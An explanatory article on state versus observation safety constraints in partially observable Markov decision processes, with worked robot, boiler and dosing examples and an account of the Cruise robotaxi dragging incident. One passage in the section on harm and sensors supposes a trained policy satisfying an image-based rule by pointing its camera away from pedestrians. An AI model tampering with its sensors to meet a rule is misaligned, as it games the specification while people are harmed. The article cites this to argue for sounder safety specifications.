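# Safety constraints on hidden states in partially observable decision processes

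## What do "true state", "observation" and "safety constraint" mean?

A safety constraint on a hidden state is a requirement about the actual state of the world, imposed on a system that has only sensor readings. For example, "never hit a pedestrian" concerns where the pedestrian actually is, but the car has only camera images to work from. Robots that handle objects, aircraft that avoid each other and pumps that dose drugs face the same problem. Researchers in control, formal verification and reinforcement learning (the training of a decision rule by trial and reward) mostly study it using a mathematical model called the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. According to *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), Åström introduced the model in 1965, Smallwood and Sondik studied algorithms for it in 1973,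 and AI researchers adopted it widely after *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998).

### The parts of a POMDP

Consider a kitchen robot that may pick up a pan. One pan in ten is hot, and gripping a hot pan would damage the robot's hand. The robot has a camera that reports "hot" or "cool" and is right 80% of the time, for hot and cool pans alike. As a POMDP, the case has these parts:

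- States. A state describes the environment at one moment. Here it has two variables, the pan (hot or cool) and the hand (empty or gripping), which makes four states.
- Actions. The robot can look, grip or leave the pan alone.
- Transition probabilities. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Gripping closes the hand; nothing the robot does changes the pan's temperature.
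- Observations. O(o | s′, a) is the probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′. If the pan is hot, looking yields "hot" with probability 0.8 and "cool" with probability 0.2.
- Rewards. R(s, a) is the payoff for taking action a in state s. Say the robot earns 1 for picking up the pan, hot or cool, so that the reward alone always favours gripping.
- A starting belief, which gives each state its probability before anything has happened: 0.1 for a hot pan, 0.9 for a cool one.

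The true state must be defined so that, once the current state and the action are fixed, knowing earlier states does not change the probabilities of what comes next. Kaelbling and colleagues call this the Markov property. It limits what a modeller may leave out of the state. If hot pans cooled over several minutes, "hot or cool" would no longer be enough, because a pan just off the flame and one about to turn cool would both count as hot but have different chances of soon being cool. The state would then need to include the pan's temperature.

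Some parts of a true state can be visible. PRISM's *Partially Observable Models*, a manual page for a program that checks probabilistic models, gives an example with three variables, where the modeller declares two observable and leaves the third hidden. A modeller can also reveal only a fact about a variable, such as whether it is positive. Similarly, the kitchen robot can observe whether its hand is closed, and only the temperature is hidden from it.

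A state can be hidden because sensors err, as the kitchen camera does, or because different states look alike even to a perfect sensor, as two identical corridors do to a lost robot. Much of the literature on exact guarantees assumes that every state produces one fixed observation, which several states may share. The standard way to model a noisy sensor under this assumption, given in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014), is to make the latest observation part of the state. Looking at a hot pan then leads, with probability 0.2, to the state "hot pan, report cool". The camera's randomness is now in the transitions, and each new state determines its observation. Results proved for fixed observations therefore hold for noisy ones too, though the model needs more states.

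### Histories, policies and beliefs

The history is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far. An observation-based policy chooses actions from the history alone. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) defines such a policy as one that must respond in the same way to any two sequences of events with the same actions and observations, even if the true states differ. A robot that grips a pan whenever its camera reports "cool" therefore grips hot pans that the camera misreports as well as cool ones, because no observation-based policy can distinguish them.

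The policy may use the whole history and often has to. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, describe a robot that must reach a goal without entering a hazard on a grid of six cells, two of which look the same to it. A policy that always makes the same move at the ambiguous observation cannot succeed, but one that goes east twice and then south can, because moving east twice makes it more likely that the robot is in the cell where south is the right move.

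Histories grow without limit, so it helps to compress them. The belief b is the probability of each true state given the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns it into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each new state, averaged over the states the environment may have been in. The factor O then weights each new state by how likely the observation is in that state. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a correctly computed belief is a complete summary of the history, so nothing else in the history would add information about the current state.

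For the pan, the prediction step changes nothing, because looking does not alter the temperature. The probability that the pan is hot and the camera reports "cool" is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the probability that the pan is cool and the camera reports "cool" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The camera therefore reports "cool" with probability 0.74, and the pan is then hot with probability 0.02/0.74, about 2.7%. The camera reports "hot" with probability 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, and the pan is then hot with probability 0.08/0.26, about 31%. Even after a "hot" report, the pan is more likely cool than hot, because hot pans are rare.

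The belief support B is a coarser summary: the set of true states that the history has not ruled out, with no probabilities attached. Its update needs no arithmetic:

B′ = { s′ : T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(o | s′, a) > 0 }

The new support contains every state that the action could have led to from some state in B and that could have produced the observation. Whether the camera reports "cool" or "hot", the support contains both a hot pan and a cool pan. If the camera's errors are independent, a second "cool" report lowers the probability of a hot pan to about 0.7% but leaves the support unchanged. Only a sensor that never mistakes a hot pan for a cool one could remove "hot" from the support.

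Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the same point with a robot moving along a four-cell corridor. The robot is equally likely to start in any of three cells that look identical, and the fourth cell is a recognisable goal. Each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. After two moves east without seeing the goal, the probability that the robot is in the easternmost cell has risen to 0.736, but the other two possible starting cells still have nonzero probability.

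The support is less detailed than the belief but more robust, because the belief is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. If the kitchen camera were really right 60% of the time, the chance of a hot pan after "cool" would be 6.9% instead of 2.7%, and a robot that relied on the wrong figure would not detect the error. The support would be the same in both cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) relies on this robustness by tracking the support with a partial model that records which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

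### Three forms of state constraint

A state constraint starts from an unsafe set, the true states that the system must not enter. For the robot, the only unsafe state is a hot pan in a closed hand; a hot pan on the stove is harmless. Some papers mark combinations of state and action as unsafe instead. Under the definition in *ConstrainedZero*, by Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, "grip while the pan is hot" would be a failure, which is equivalent in this example. An observation constraint is a rule over what the policy receives, such as "do not grip after a hot report". A robot can obey this rule in every run and still sometimes pick up a hot pan.

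The state constraint comes in three strengths.

A hard constraint requires that the probability of ever entering the unsafe set be zero. Junges and colleagues count a belief as unsafe if its support, the set of states with nonzero probability, contains even one unsafe state. They show that whether a safe policy exists from a belief depends only on its support. Gripping after a "cool" report leads to a belief whose support includes a hot pan in a closed hand, so it violates the hard constraint. With this camera, the only policy that satisfies the constraint is never to grip, though better sensors can allow other policies.

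A chance constraint allows some risk, but the probability of entering the unsafe set at any point in the run must not exceed a bound Δ. With Δ = 0, it becomes the hard constraint. Moss and colleagues note that users find such bounds easy to set, since industries such as aviation already state their requirements as target failure probabilities. For a single action, the risk is the sum of the belief over the states in which that action fails. For gripping, this is the probability that the pan is hot. Under a 5% bound, the robot may grip after the observation "cool", when the risk is 2.7%, but not after "hot", when it is 31%.

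Those figures describe the risk after the camera has reported. Before it reports, a robot that plans to grip only after "cool" has a 2% chance of gripping a hot pan, because in 26% of runs it will not grip. A chance constraint normally applies from the starting belief, so 2% is the figure to compare with the bound. *RAO* (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) gives an algorithm for finding the best policy under such a constraint and tests it on restoring power supplies. The probability of failure from a given belief onwards is usually called execution risk.

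An expected-cost constraint assigns a cost to time spent in unsafe states and limits the average total. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, write this as E[Σ γᵗ C(s, a)] ≤ ĉ, where C is the cost at each step t, γ is a discount that gives later costs less weight, and ĉ is the limit. The state is hidden from the policy, so planning uses the cost averaged over the policy's belief.

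The average total cost and the probability of failure are different quantities. One of the sample requirements in Kwiatkowska and colleagues is that a robot enter a hazard at most 1.5 times on average in its first 20 steps. A robot that enters the hazard exactly once in every run satisfies that, and its probability of entering is 100%. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, whose method trains controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, likewise treat the two forms as not equivalent, although a suitable cost can make the expected-cost form imply the chance form. A simple version of that cost is 1 for every unsafe step, without discounting. Every run that enters the unsafe set then costs at least 1, so the average cost cannot be smaller than the probability of entering, and a limit of 0.05 on the cost guarantees a risk of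 at most 5%. The reverse fails when violations last. Suppose the robot holds whatever it grips for four seconds and each second of contact with a hot pan costs 1:

| Policy | Probability of gripping a hot pan | Hard constraint | Chance constraint (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never grip | 0 | kept | kept | 0 |
| Grip only after "cool" | 0.02 | broken | kept | 0.08 |
| Grip whatever the report | 0.10 | broken | broken | 0.40 |

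Gripping after "cool" keeps the 5% chance constraint and would break an expected-cost limit of 0.05.

### Rules about the past

Some safety rules seem to restrict sequences of events rather than states. For example, a snapshot of the patient does not show whether someone has broken the rule "no second dose within an hour". Such a rule can be written as a constraint on states if the state includes the relevant part of the past. For a dosing pump that acts every ten minutes, this takes two extra variables: a timer that counts the minutes since the last dose and stops at 60, and a flag that starts at 0. Each dose restarts the timer, and a dose given while the timer reads less than 60 sets the flag to 1 permanently. The unsafe set is then every state with the flag at 1, and all three forms of constraint apply to it unchanged. The timer has seven values and the flag has two, so the model can have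 up to fourteen times as many states.

The same construction works for any rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a device with finitely many internal states that reads events one at a time. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) has an automaton for a rule against two left moves or two right moves in a row, with a special state that marks a violation. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the general method for rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The method translates the rule into an automaton, then pairs each state of the model with each state of the automaton.

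A memory variable can also turn a chance constraint into an expected-cost constraint. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds a variable that equals 1 at the first state that violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. Its total over a run is 1 if the run ever violates the constraint and 0 if not, so the average total is the probability of failure. If only the kitchen robot's first second of contact counts toward the cost, gripping after "cool" has an expected cost of 0.02 however long the robot holds on.

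In drug dosing, the past also matters because earlier doses are still acting, so a blood glucose reading alone lacks the Markov property, whatever the safety rule is. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (Basu, Legault and colleagues, 2023) restores the property by adding one variable, a running total of doses called the effective action. Each step multiplies the old total by a constant λ < 1 and adds the latest dose: e′ = λe + a. This assumes that a drug's effect decays exponentially and that the effects of separate doses add up. On a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, policies with this extra variable were competitive with recurrent neural networks, which learn to summarise the history, and needed much less time and memory.

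Adding a variable to the state makes clear what the rule means, but the policy must still be able to track that variable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) compared policies with and without a summary of the history, and those without it could not fully comply with rules that depended on the past. The pump's timer is easy to track because the pump can calculate its exact value from its own history of doses. If a nurse may have given an unrecorded dose by hand, the timer is hidden, like the pan's temperature, and the pump has only a belief about whether the hour is up.

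## Why are safety constraints written over the state instead of the observations?

A drug pump that cannot detect unrecorded doses cannot reliably follow the rule "no second dose within an hour". Its designer could change the rule to "no dose within an hour of the last recorded one", which is easier to follow. The pump could then always check whether it had complied, but a patient who had received an unrecorded dose by hand could still get an overdose. Researchers who write constraints over the true state accept the harder rule for several reasons.

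### States are easier to describe than images

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, argue that safety can be defined only with respect to the true state. They note that in control theory and formal verification, a state consists of a few meaningful variables, such as positions and speeds, so an engineer can specify which values are unsafe. Researchers who train a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands have no such variables. Work on making these networks robust had mostly treated safety as part of the reward, combined with efficiency.

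Wu and colleagues separate the state from the observations by modeling each observation as a function of the state, o = f(s), where o contains far more numbers than s. They place a hard constraint on the state over a fixed time horizon. In their simulated highway, a state is unsafe if the car has collided or is within one unit of another vehicle. Their method for certifying policies against altered images builds on this definition.

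*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a simulated car whose state is three numbers, two coordinates and a heading. The car must stay out of a disc with a radius of half a metre, so the unsafe set is x² + y² < 0.5². Its camera image has 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers. Nobody could specify by hand which images show the car inside the disc, and a new floor colour would change which images those are.

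If every image is a function of the state, the images that unsafe states produce form a well-defined set, so "only" is too strong. But people cannot read that set, check it or argue about it.

Some failures are even easier to specify with images than with coordinates. Nakamura and colleagues also had a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A spill is hard to express in coordinates because it depends on the shape of the bag and the position of every sweet, but anyone can recognise one in a photograph, so they trained a classifier on images labelled safe or unsafe. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user supply an image of a situation to avoid while the robot is running, and counts as a failure anything whose similarity to that image exceeds a calibrated threshold.

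These systems use images to convey a constraint, but the constraint is still about the table. In *AnySafe*, the training labels mark failures that are visible in the observation, so a spill of sweets hidden behind the bag would be labelled "safe". Anyone who calls that label a mistake is already applying a rule about where the sweets are. Ease of description is therefore a good reason to write many rules over states, but it is not a sufficient one.

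### Harm, sensors and look-alike states

Whether a car injures a pedestrian depends on whether it hits them, not on what its camera records. A policy can satisfy a rule about images by changing the images. For example, a car that must never receive a picture of a pedestrian within two metres of its bumper will comply if its camera points at the sky. Training with such a rule can reward a policy for pointing the camera away from pedestrians, a mild form of sensor tampering.

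A safety constraint on the state also still applies when the sensors change. *Controllers with Minimal Observation Power (Application to Timed Systems)* (Bulychev, Cassez and colleagues, 2012) studies a design problem in which the designer has a fixed safety condition on the state and a list of facts that sensors could report, with a cost for each set of facts. The algorithm picks a set, checks whether a controller with only that information can keep the system safe, and repeats until it finds the cheapest set that suffices. When a set fails, the algorithm skips all its subsets, because a controller with less information cannot do better. The sets can be compared only because the safety condition is the same for all of them.

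If the kitchen robot follows the rule "do not grip after a hot report" and grips after every "cool" report, it picks up a hot pan in 2% of runs with the 80% accurate camera. With a 60% accurate camera, the risk doubles to 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, even though the rule is the same. If a thermometer replaces the camera, the rule no longer means anything. The constraint "never hold a hot pan" needs no editing in either case, although the designer must still recompute the policy and any guarantee about it for the new sensor.

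The most basic reason is that a safe state and an unsafe one can produce the same observation. Take a boiler that can withstand 12 bar and has a gauge that stops at 10. Suppose the pressure is either 10 bar, which is safe, or 15 bar, which is not:

| True pressure | Gauge | State constraint: at most 12 bar | Gauge must stay below 10 | Gauge may show 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bar | 10 | kept | broken (too strict) | kept |
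| 15 bar | 10 | broken | broken | kept (too lax) |

A boiler's gauge can read 10 both when the boiler is in no danger and when it may burst. A rule based only on the gauge reading must treat these two states the same way, so it either forbids the safe one or permits the dangerous one.

The controller has the same problem, because an observation-based policy cannot respond differently to identical observation histories. With only a reading of 10 to go on, a controller under a hard constraint must open the relief valve in both states. The strict gauge rule would have required the same action, so the state constraint may seem to offer no advantage.

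Under the state constraint, this caution lasts only as long as the uncertainty. If the burner has not been on long enough to push the pressure past 10 bar, the controller can leave the valve shut and still satisfy the constraint, even though the same boiler would violate the strict gauge rule. A designer could write a subtler rule over the whole history of readings and burner settings, but they would have to derive it from the state constraint by working out which histories leave 15 bar possible and forbidding those.

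How much strictness costs depends on how much safety can vary between states that look alike. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, work this out for learned representations, but their example needs only a sensor that misses one coordinate. The system has coordinates x₁ and x₂, the controller receives x₁ alone, and a state is safe when h is at least zero. In one version,

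h = 1 − x₁ − ℓ tanh(x₂)

where ℓ is a positive constant and tanh(x₂) always lies between −1 and 1. A rule over x₁ has to assume the worst value of x₂, so it must require x₁ ≤ 1 − ℓ. With ℓ = 0.3 the limit is 0.7, even though every x₁ up to 1 is safe when x₂ is zero.

If the last term is ℓx₂ instead, h can fall without limit, so no rule over x₁ is strict enough. Mootz and colleagues construct two runs in which the controller receives x₁ = 0 forever. In one, x₂ stays at zero and the system is always safe. In the other, x₂ starts slightly above zero and grows exponentially, so the system becomes arbitrarily unsafe. Any monitor that has only the controller's inputs and outputs must classify both runs the same way.

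### When the two kinds of constraint coincide

The choice between states and observations doesn't matter when situations that look the same are always equally safe. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) calls an objective visible if, whenever one run satisfies it, so does every other run with the same observations. If the gauge reads accurately up to 20 bar, the boiler's pressure limit is visible, and an engineer loses nothing by writing it over the gauge readings. Conventions differ, even between two papers that share three authors. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) defines every objective over observations, which makes all of them visible. The 2009 paper defines safety over states and treats visible objectives as a special case.

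The definition compares whole runs, so a violation of a visible constraint can still go unnoticed when it happens. Suppose a damage alarm in the kitchen robot's hand always goes off one second after the robot grips a hot pan, and never otherwise. No run with a burned hand then looks like a safe run, so the constraint is visible, but the robot still cannot tell a hot pan from a cool one before it grips. Wu and colleagues similarly assume that it is easy to establish that a state is unsafe once the system has entered it. This is plausible for their example of a car crash, but less so for a drug that slowly damages a patient's kidneys.

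Even when a violation is obvious as soon as it happens, the danger beforehand may be hidden. An example in the 2009 paper has three safe states that share one observation and an unsafe state with its own observation. The system starts by moving at random into one of two safe states. It stays safe forever in one of them but can reach the unsafe state from the other. The controller receives the same observation in both, so it can't tell that it is in the dangerous one until the failure occurs. When violations are observable, the controller can tell whether the system has failed, but preventing failure is a harder problem.

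### What observation constraints do well

Bulychev and colleagues define safety as a condition on states, but assume that the controller can observe whether the condition holds. They consider this reasonable because a controller should be able to detect whether it has lost. Observable conditions are also practical. A monitor can compare a gauge reading with a limit, sound an alarm and log the breach without a model of the boiler or an estimate of its true pressure. An operator can understand the alarm, and an inspector can read the log.

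Observation constraints also simplify synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a specification. A standard method, the subset construction, replaces each state with a set of states that the controller cannot distinguish, much like the belief support. The controller can always compute which set it is in, so algorithms for fully observed problems apply. But if some states in a set satisfy the objective and others do not, it is unclear whether the set should count as satisfying it. Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* as first making the objective visible and then applying the subset construction. They do both at once by pairing the sets with an automaton that tracks the objective along the run.

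A hard constraint on states is easy to convert into one that can be checked from observations. Junges and colleagues' rule does this by counting a belief as unsafe if its support contains even one unsafe state. The rule is stricter than the original constraint, but it excludes no policy that is safe with certainty, because such a policy must be safe in every state its history allows. An engineer can therefore specify a hard constraint over states and let a program derive the observation rule that enforces it. The same rule can be too strict for a chance constraint, which may allow a history that leaves a small probability of an unsafe state.

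Some rules are about observations. A home robot that must not record faces breaks the rule when a recognisable face enters its memory. A rule about who is in the room would not capture this, since a guest can sit in front of the camera with their back to it. The modeller can still write the privacy rule as a state constraint by including the robot's recording in the state, just as the kitchen model can include the latest camera report. Any observation constraint can be rewritten this way, but the boiler example shows that some state constraints cannot be written over observations, so a designer can express more rules with states.

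### Can anyone monitor a rule about hidden variables?

An engineer might object that "stay below 12 bar" is meaningless if no instrument on the boiler reads above 10, because nobody can tell whether the controller is obeying it. It may seem more honest to write a rule that somebody can check.

Safety constraints are written over the state because specifying a rule, enforcing it and checking it are separate tasks, and the people or components doing them can have different information. A designer specifies the rule by deciding which states count as violations, which requires no sensor. The component that enforces the rule has to work from observations while the system runs, so it may be stricter than the rule, as when the boiler's controller opens the valve at 10 bar because it cannot rule out 15. Whoever checks whether the system kept the rule often knows more than the controller did.

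In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the policy receives images, from which one network predicts the positions of other vehicles and another chooses an action. The researchers, however, always use the simulator's true state to count collisions and other violations. They add that developers of any safety-critical system need to log and annotate its training runs carefully anyway, for testing and debugging. Outside a simulator, whoever checks for violations may have other evidence, such as a second gauge, a laboratory blood test or a witness.

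This answer works only where someone can eventually obtain such evidence. If nothing anywhere measures x₂ in the example from Mootz and colleagues, "keep h above zero" still has a meaning, but confidence that the system obeys it rests entirely on the model. The objection that nobody can verify compliance is then correct. Rewriting the rule over x₁ would hide that problem without making the system safer, whereas the state constraint at least shows which measurement is missing. Tests in simulation reveal the simulator's true state, but the simulator may lack the conditions that cause accidents on the road.

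### Choosing the state variables

A state constraint can cover only what the modeller includes in the state. In the highway experiments, the network that chooses actions uses the predicted positions of the two nearest vehicles, and the unsafe set concerns collisions and distances between vehicles. Nobody can write a rule about pedestrians using those variables. This omission is harmless on a simulated highway but would be serious on a city street.

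The condition that decides when observations are enough also applies to the state. If two real situations have the same values for every state variable but only one is safe, any constraint over those variables will be too strict or too lax. The low-dimensional states that Wu and colleagues value carry this risk because they are made readable by leaving things out. Adding variables makes the model larger, and the system must estimate each new quantity from its sensors. The designer has to judge in advance which facts could determine whether harm occurs.

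One such fact is whether a person is underneath the vehicle. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her too. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection subsystem determined whether the car should pull over or stay put, based on factors such as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly classified the impact as lateral and made the car pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward.

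Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from the investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began to move again about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged the pedestrian roughly 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. The system did what its designers intended for a side impact, so it followed a rule such as "after a perceived side impact, pull out of traffic" while breaking the rule "never drive with a person under the car".

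The raw observations in this case did contain the missing fact. Koopman reports that a side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and that the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car had also tracked her until shortly before the impact, so its own history gave strong reason to suspect she was nearby. This information was lost when the software classified the collision as a "side impact", because that label covers both crashes after which pulling over is sensible and crashes after which it is disastrous.

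Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless units and reported that the updated subsystem would have kept the car where it was. It estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025. By then, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise had gone out of business and none of its driving software was in use on public roads.

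A rule over the true state would not have protected the pedestrian by itself. A car with the same perception, programmed to stay still if it detected a person underneath, would have detected nobody and driven off. But under a state constraint, the designers have to settle whether the evidence rules out a person under the car before it may move, instead of which type of collision has just occurred. Koopman recommends a requirement of this kind. After a crash, an automated vehicle should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be beneath it. If the sensors cannot establish this, he would have the car wait briefly for a remote operator, even if it blocks traffic.

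## When can a policy that sees only observations satisfy a state constraint with certainty?

A car that stays still after a crash obeys the rule "never drive with a person under the car" whether or not anyone is there. When no action is safe in every state consistent with the observations, a policy that cannot see the state must take a risk that a fully informed policy could avoid. For a POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations, an exact test can determine whether any observation-based policy satisfies a hard constraint.

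### The subset construction

The subset construction can test whether such a policy exists. It replaces the hidden state with the belief support, the set of states not yet ruled out. Reif used it in 1984 for safety in two-player games of incomplete information, and the 2007 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues extends it to every objective over observations. The 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues applies it to POMDPs whose unsafe states may be hidden. A policy fails a hard constraint if a bad outcome is possible at all, so it makes no difference that an opponent chooses the next state in a game while chance chooses it in a POMDP.

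The procedure has three steps:

1. List every non-empty set of states that has no unsafe member.
2. For each set on the list, look for an action after which the new support is still on the list, whatever observation arrives. If there is no such action, delete the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass deletes nothing.

A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, so the deletions must stop. The sets that remain are called "manageable". Some observation-based policy satisfies the hard constraint exactly when the starting support is manageable.

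### Why the test is exact

First, suppose the starting support is manageable. Every manageable set has at least one action that leads only to manageable sets, so the policy can pick one such action for each set and always use it. The support then stays manageable at every step. The true state is always in the support, and manageable sets contain no unsafe states, so the system never enters an unsafe state. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) gives a short proof by induction along these lines.

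Conversely, suppose some policy satisfies the constraint with certainty, and consider the collection of all supports that can arise while it runs. None of them contains an unsafe state. If one did, some possible run would produce the same history and end in that state, and the policy could not avoid that run, because it acts on the history alone. From each support in the collection, the policy takes some action, and every support that can result is also in the collection. The procedure therefore deletes none of them, because a support in the collection can lose its last good action only after another support in the collection has been deleted. The starting support is in the collection, so it is manageable.

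The procedure uses only whether each probability is zero, so errors in the probabilities don't affect its result unless they change which ones are zero. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, give this robustness as a reason to study questions about probability one. But if the modeller assigns probability zero to something that can happen, the procedure may approve an unsafe policy.

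For safety constraints, "with certainty" and "with probability one" mean the same thing. A violation happens after finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the sequence leading to it also has positive probability. The two can differ when the aim is to reach a goal. Someone who tosses a coin forever will eventually get heads with probability one, but not with certainty, because an endless run of tails is possible.

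This difference explains why randomising can help a policy reach a goal but cannot help it stay safe. In a game from the 2007 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues, the opponent repeatedly moves to one of two positions that look the same to the player, who must guess which. A player who guesses at random eventually wins with probability one, but the opponent can defeat any fixed sequence of guesses. If a randomised policy is certain to obey a safety constraint, replacing each random choice with one of the actions it might have selected gives a policy that is also safe, because every run of the new policy was already a possible run of the old one.

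### A common safe action

Suppose the boiler has two relief lines, A and B, one of which is cracked. Opening the cracked line fills the room with steam, opening the intact one makes the boiler permanently safe, and leaving both shut bursts the boiler. Nothing on the control panel shows which line is cracked.

| Action | Line A is cracked | Line B is cracked |
|---|---|---|
| Open A | unsafe | safe |
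| Open B | safe | unsafe |
| Leave both shut | unsafe | unsafe |

A controller that could see the crack would never cause an accident. The states "A cracked" and "B cracked" are both safe to be in, and each has a safe action, but no action is safe in both. The procedure therefore deletes the set {A cracked, B cracked}, and no observation-based policy can satisfy the hard constraint. Choosing the action by coin toss would cause an accident half the time.

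The set {A cracked} on its own is manageable, because opening B is safe. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) uses such manageable subsets to calculate lower bounds on the probability of success. If the controller's belief gives a 99% probability that A is the cracked line, opening B keeps the boiler safe with at least 99% probability, which may be enough for a chance constraint but not for a hard one.

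The same action must be safe in every state in the support, and checking the states two at a time is not enough. Suppose the boiler has a third line, C, and exactly one of the three lines is cracked. For any two possible cracks, opening the remaining line is safe. But if all three cracks are possible, no line is certain to be safe to open.

The action must also lead to a set from which the constraint can still be satisfied. If the boiler could hold its pressure for another minute, leaving both lines shut would be safe for that minute. The procedure's first pass would then keep the set from before the minute and delete the set from after it. A later pass would delete the earlier set too, because its only safe action led to a deleted set.

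The kitchen robot is better off, because it can always leave the pan alone, though that earns no reward. Now suppose the robot can also wait until the pan is cool, and that waiting always works. The robot can wait and then grip, without ever using its camera:

| Moment | Belief support |
|---|---|
| Start | hot pan and empty hand; cool pan and empty hand |
| After waiting | cool pan and empty hand |
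| After gripping | cool pan and gripping hand |

Under this policy, no belief support contains a hot pan in a closed hand, so the policy is certain to satisfy the constraint, and it earns the reward every time. This depends on the assumption that waiting always cools the pan. If a burner might still be lit under one pan in a million, "hot pan and empty hand" stays in the support after waiting, and gripping violates the hard constraint. If the modeller left burners out of the model, the policy would pass the test, but the robot would eventually damage its hand.

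In this example, the robot ends up knowing that the pan is cool. With a heatproof glove, it could grip the pan at once and never learn whether the pan had been hot. A policy can therefore satisfy a hard constraint without knowing the true state. It needs an action that is safe in every state still possible, and every support that may follow must also have such an action.

### Why a policy may need a memory

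An example in the 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues shows how a policy can stay safe forever without identifying the state, and how much it may have to remember. From a visible starting state, the system moves at random into one of several hidden loops whose lengths are prime numbers. The states in all the loops look the same. Most actions either move the system one step around its loop or return it to the start, with equal probability.

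With two loops, of lengths 2 and 3, there are three actions. Action 1 is unsafe at the last state of the 2-loop, and action 2 is unsafe at the last state of the 3-loop. A reset action, which returns the system to the start, is safe only at the last state of either loop. No single action is always safe, so a policy that responds to the current observation alone will eventually fail. A policy that counts its steps since entering a loop can stay safe:

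| Steps in the loop | Possible danger | Safe choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reset is unsafe in both loops | action 1 or 2 |
| 2 | the 2-loop is at its last state | action 2 |
| 3 | the 3-loop is at its last state | action 1 |
| 4 | the 2-loop is at its last state | action 2 |
| 5 | reset is unsafe in both loops | action 1 or 2 |
| 6 | both loops are at their last state | reset |

The policy never determines which loop it is in. It only has to track when both loops would be at their last state, which takes a count up to 2 × 3 = 6. If the loop lengths are the first ten primes, the loops have 129 states in total, but the count must reach the product of the primes, about 6.5 billion. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no policy with fewer memory states than this product can stay safe, even if it randomises.

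Conversely, a policy never needs more memory than it takes to store the current support. *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information* (Gripon and Serre, 2009) describes how to run such a policy as a finite machine. Each state of the machine is a possible support, which the machine updates after each action and observation.

Safety is unusually simple because policies based only on the support of the belief are enough. Chatterjee and colleagues show that when the objective is to enter bad states only finitely often, a finite-memory policy can sometimes succeed with probability one where every support-based policy fails.

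The support also contains too little information to determine whether the system can stay safe with positive probability. In the 2009 paper's example, two states look alike but only one can lead to failure, and the support contains both at every step. A model built from supports therefore has the same chance of failure at each step and is certain to fail eventually, whereas the actual system never fails if it starts in the safe one. The correct test is whether the system can reach, without entering an unsafe state, a single state from which a policy can guarantee safety.

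### Controllability and observability

Control engineers have a parallel theorem for discrete-event systems, which describe a factory or railway by the sequences of events it can produce. A supervisor can detect only the observable events and disable only the controllable ones. The designer specifies a set K of permitted sequences, which includes every initial part of a permitted sequence.

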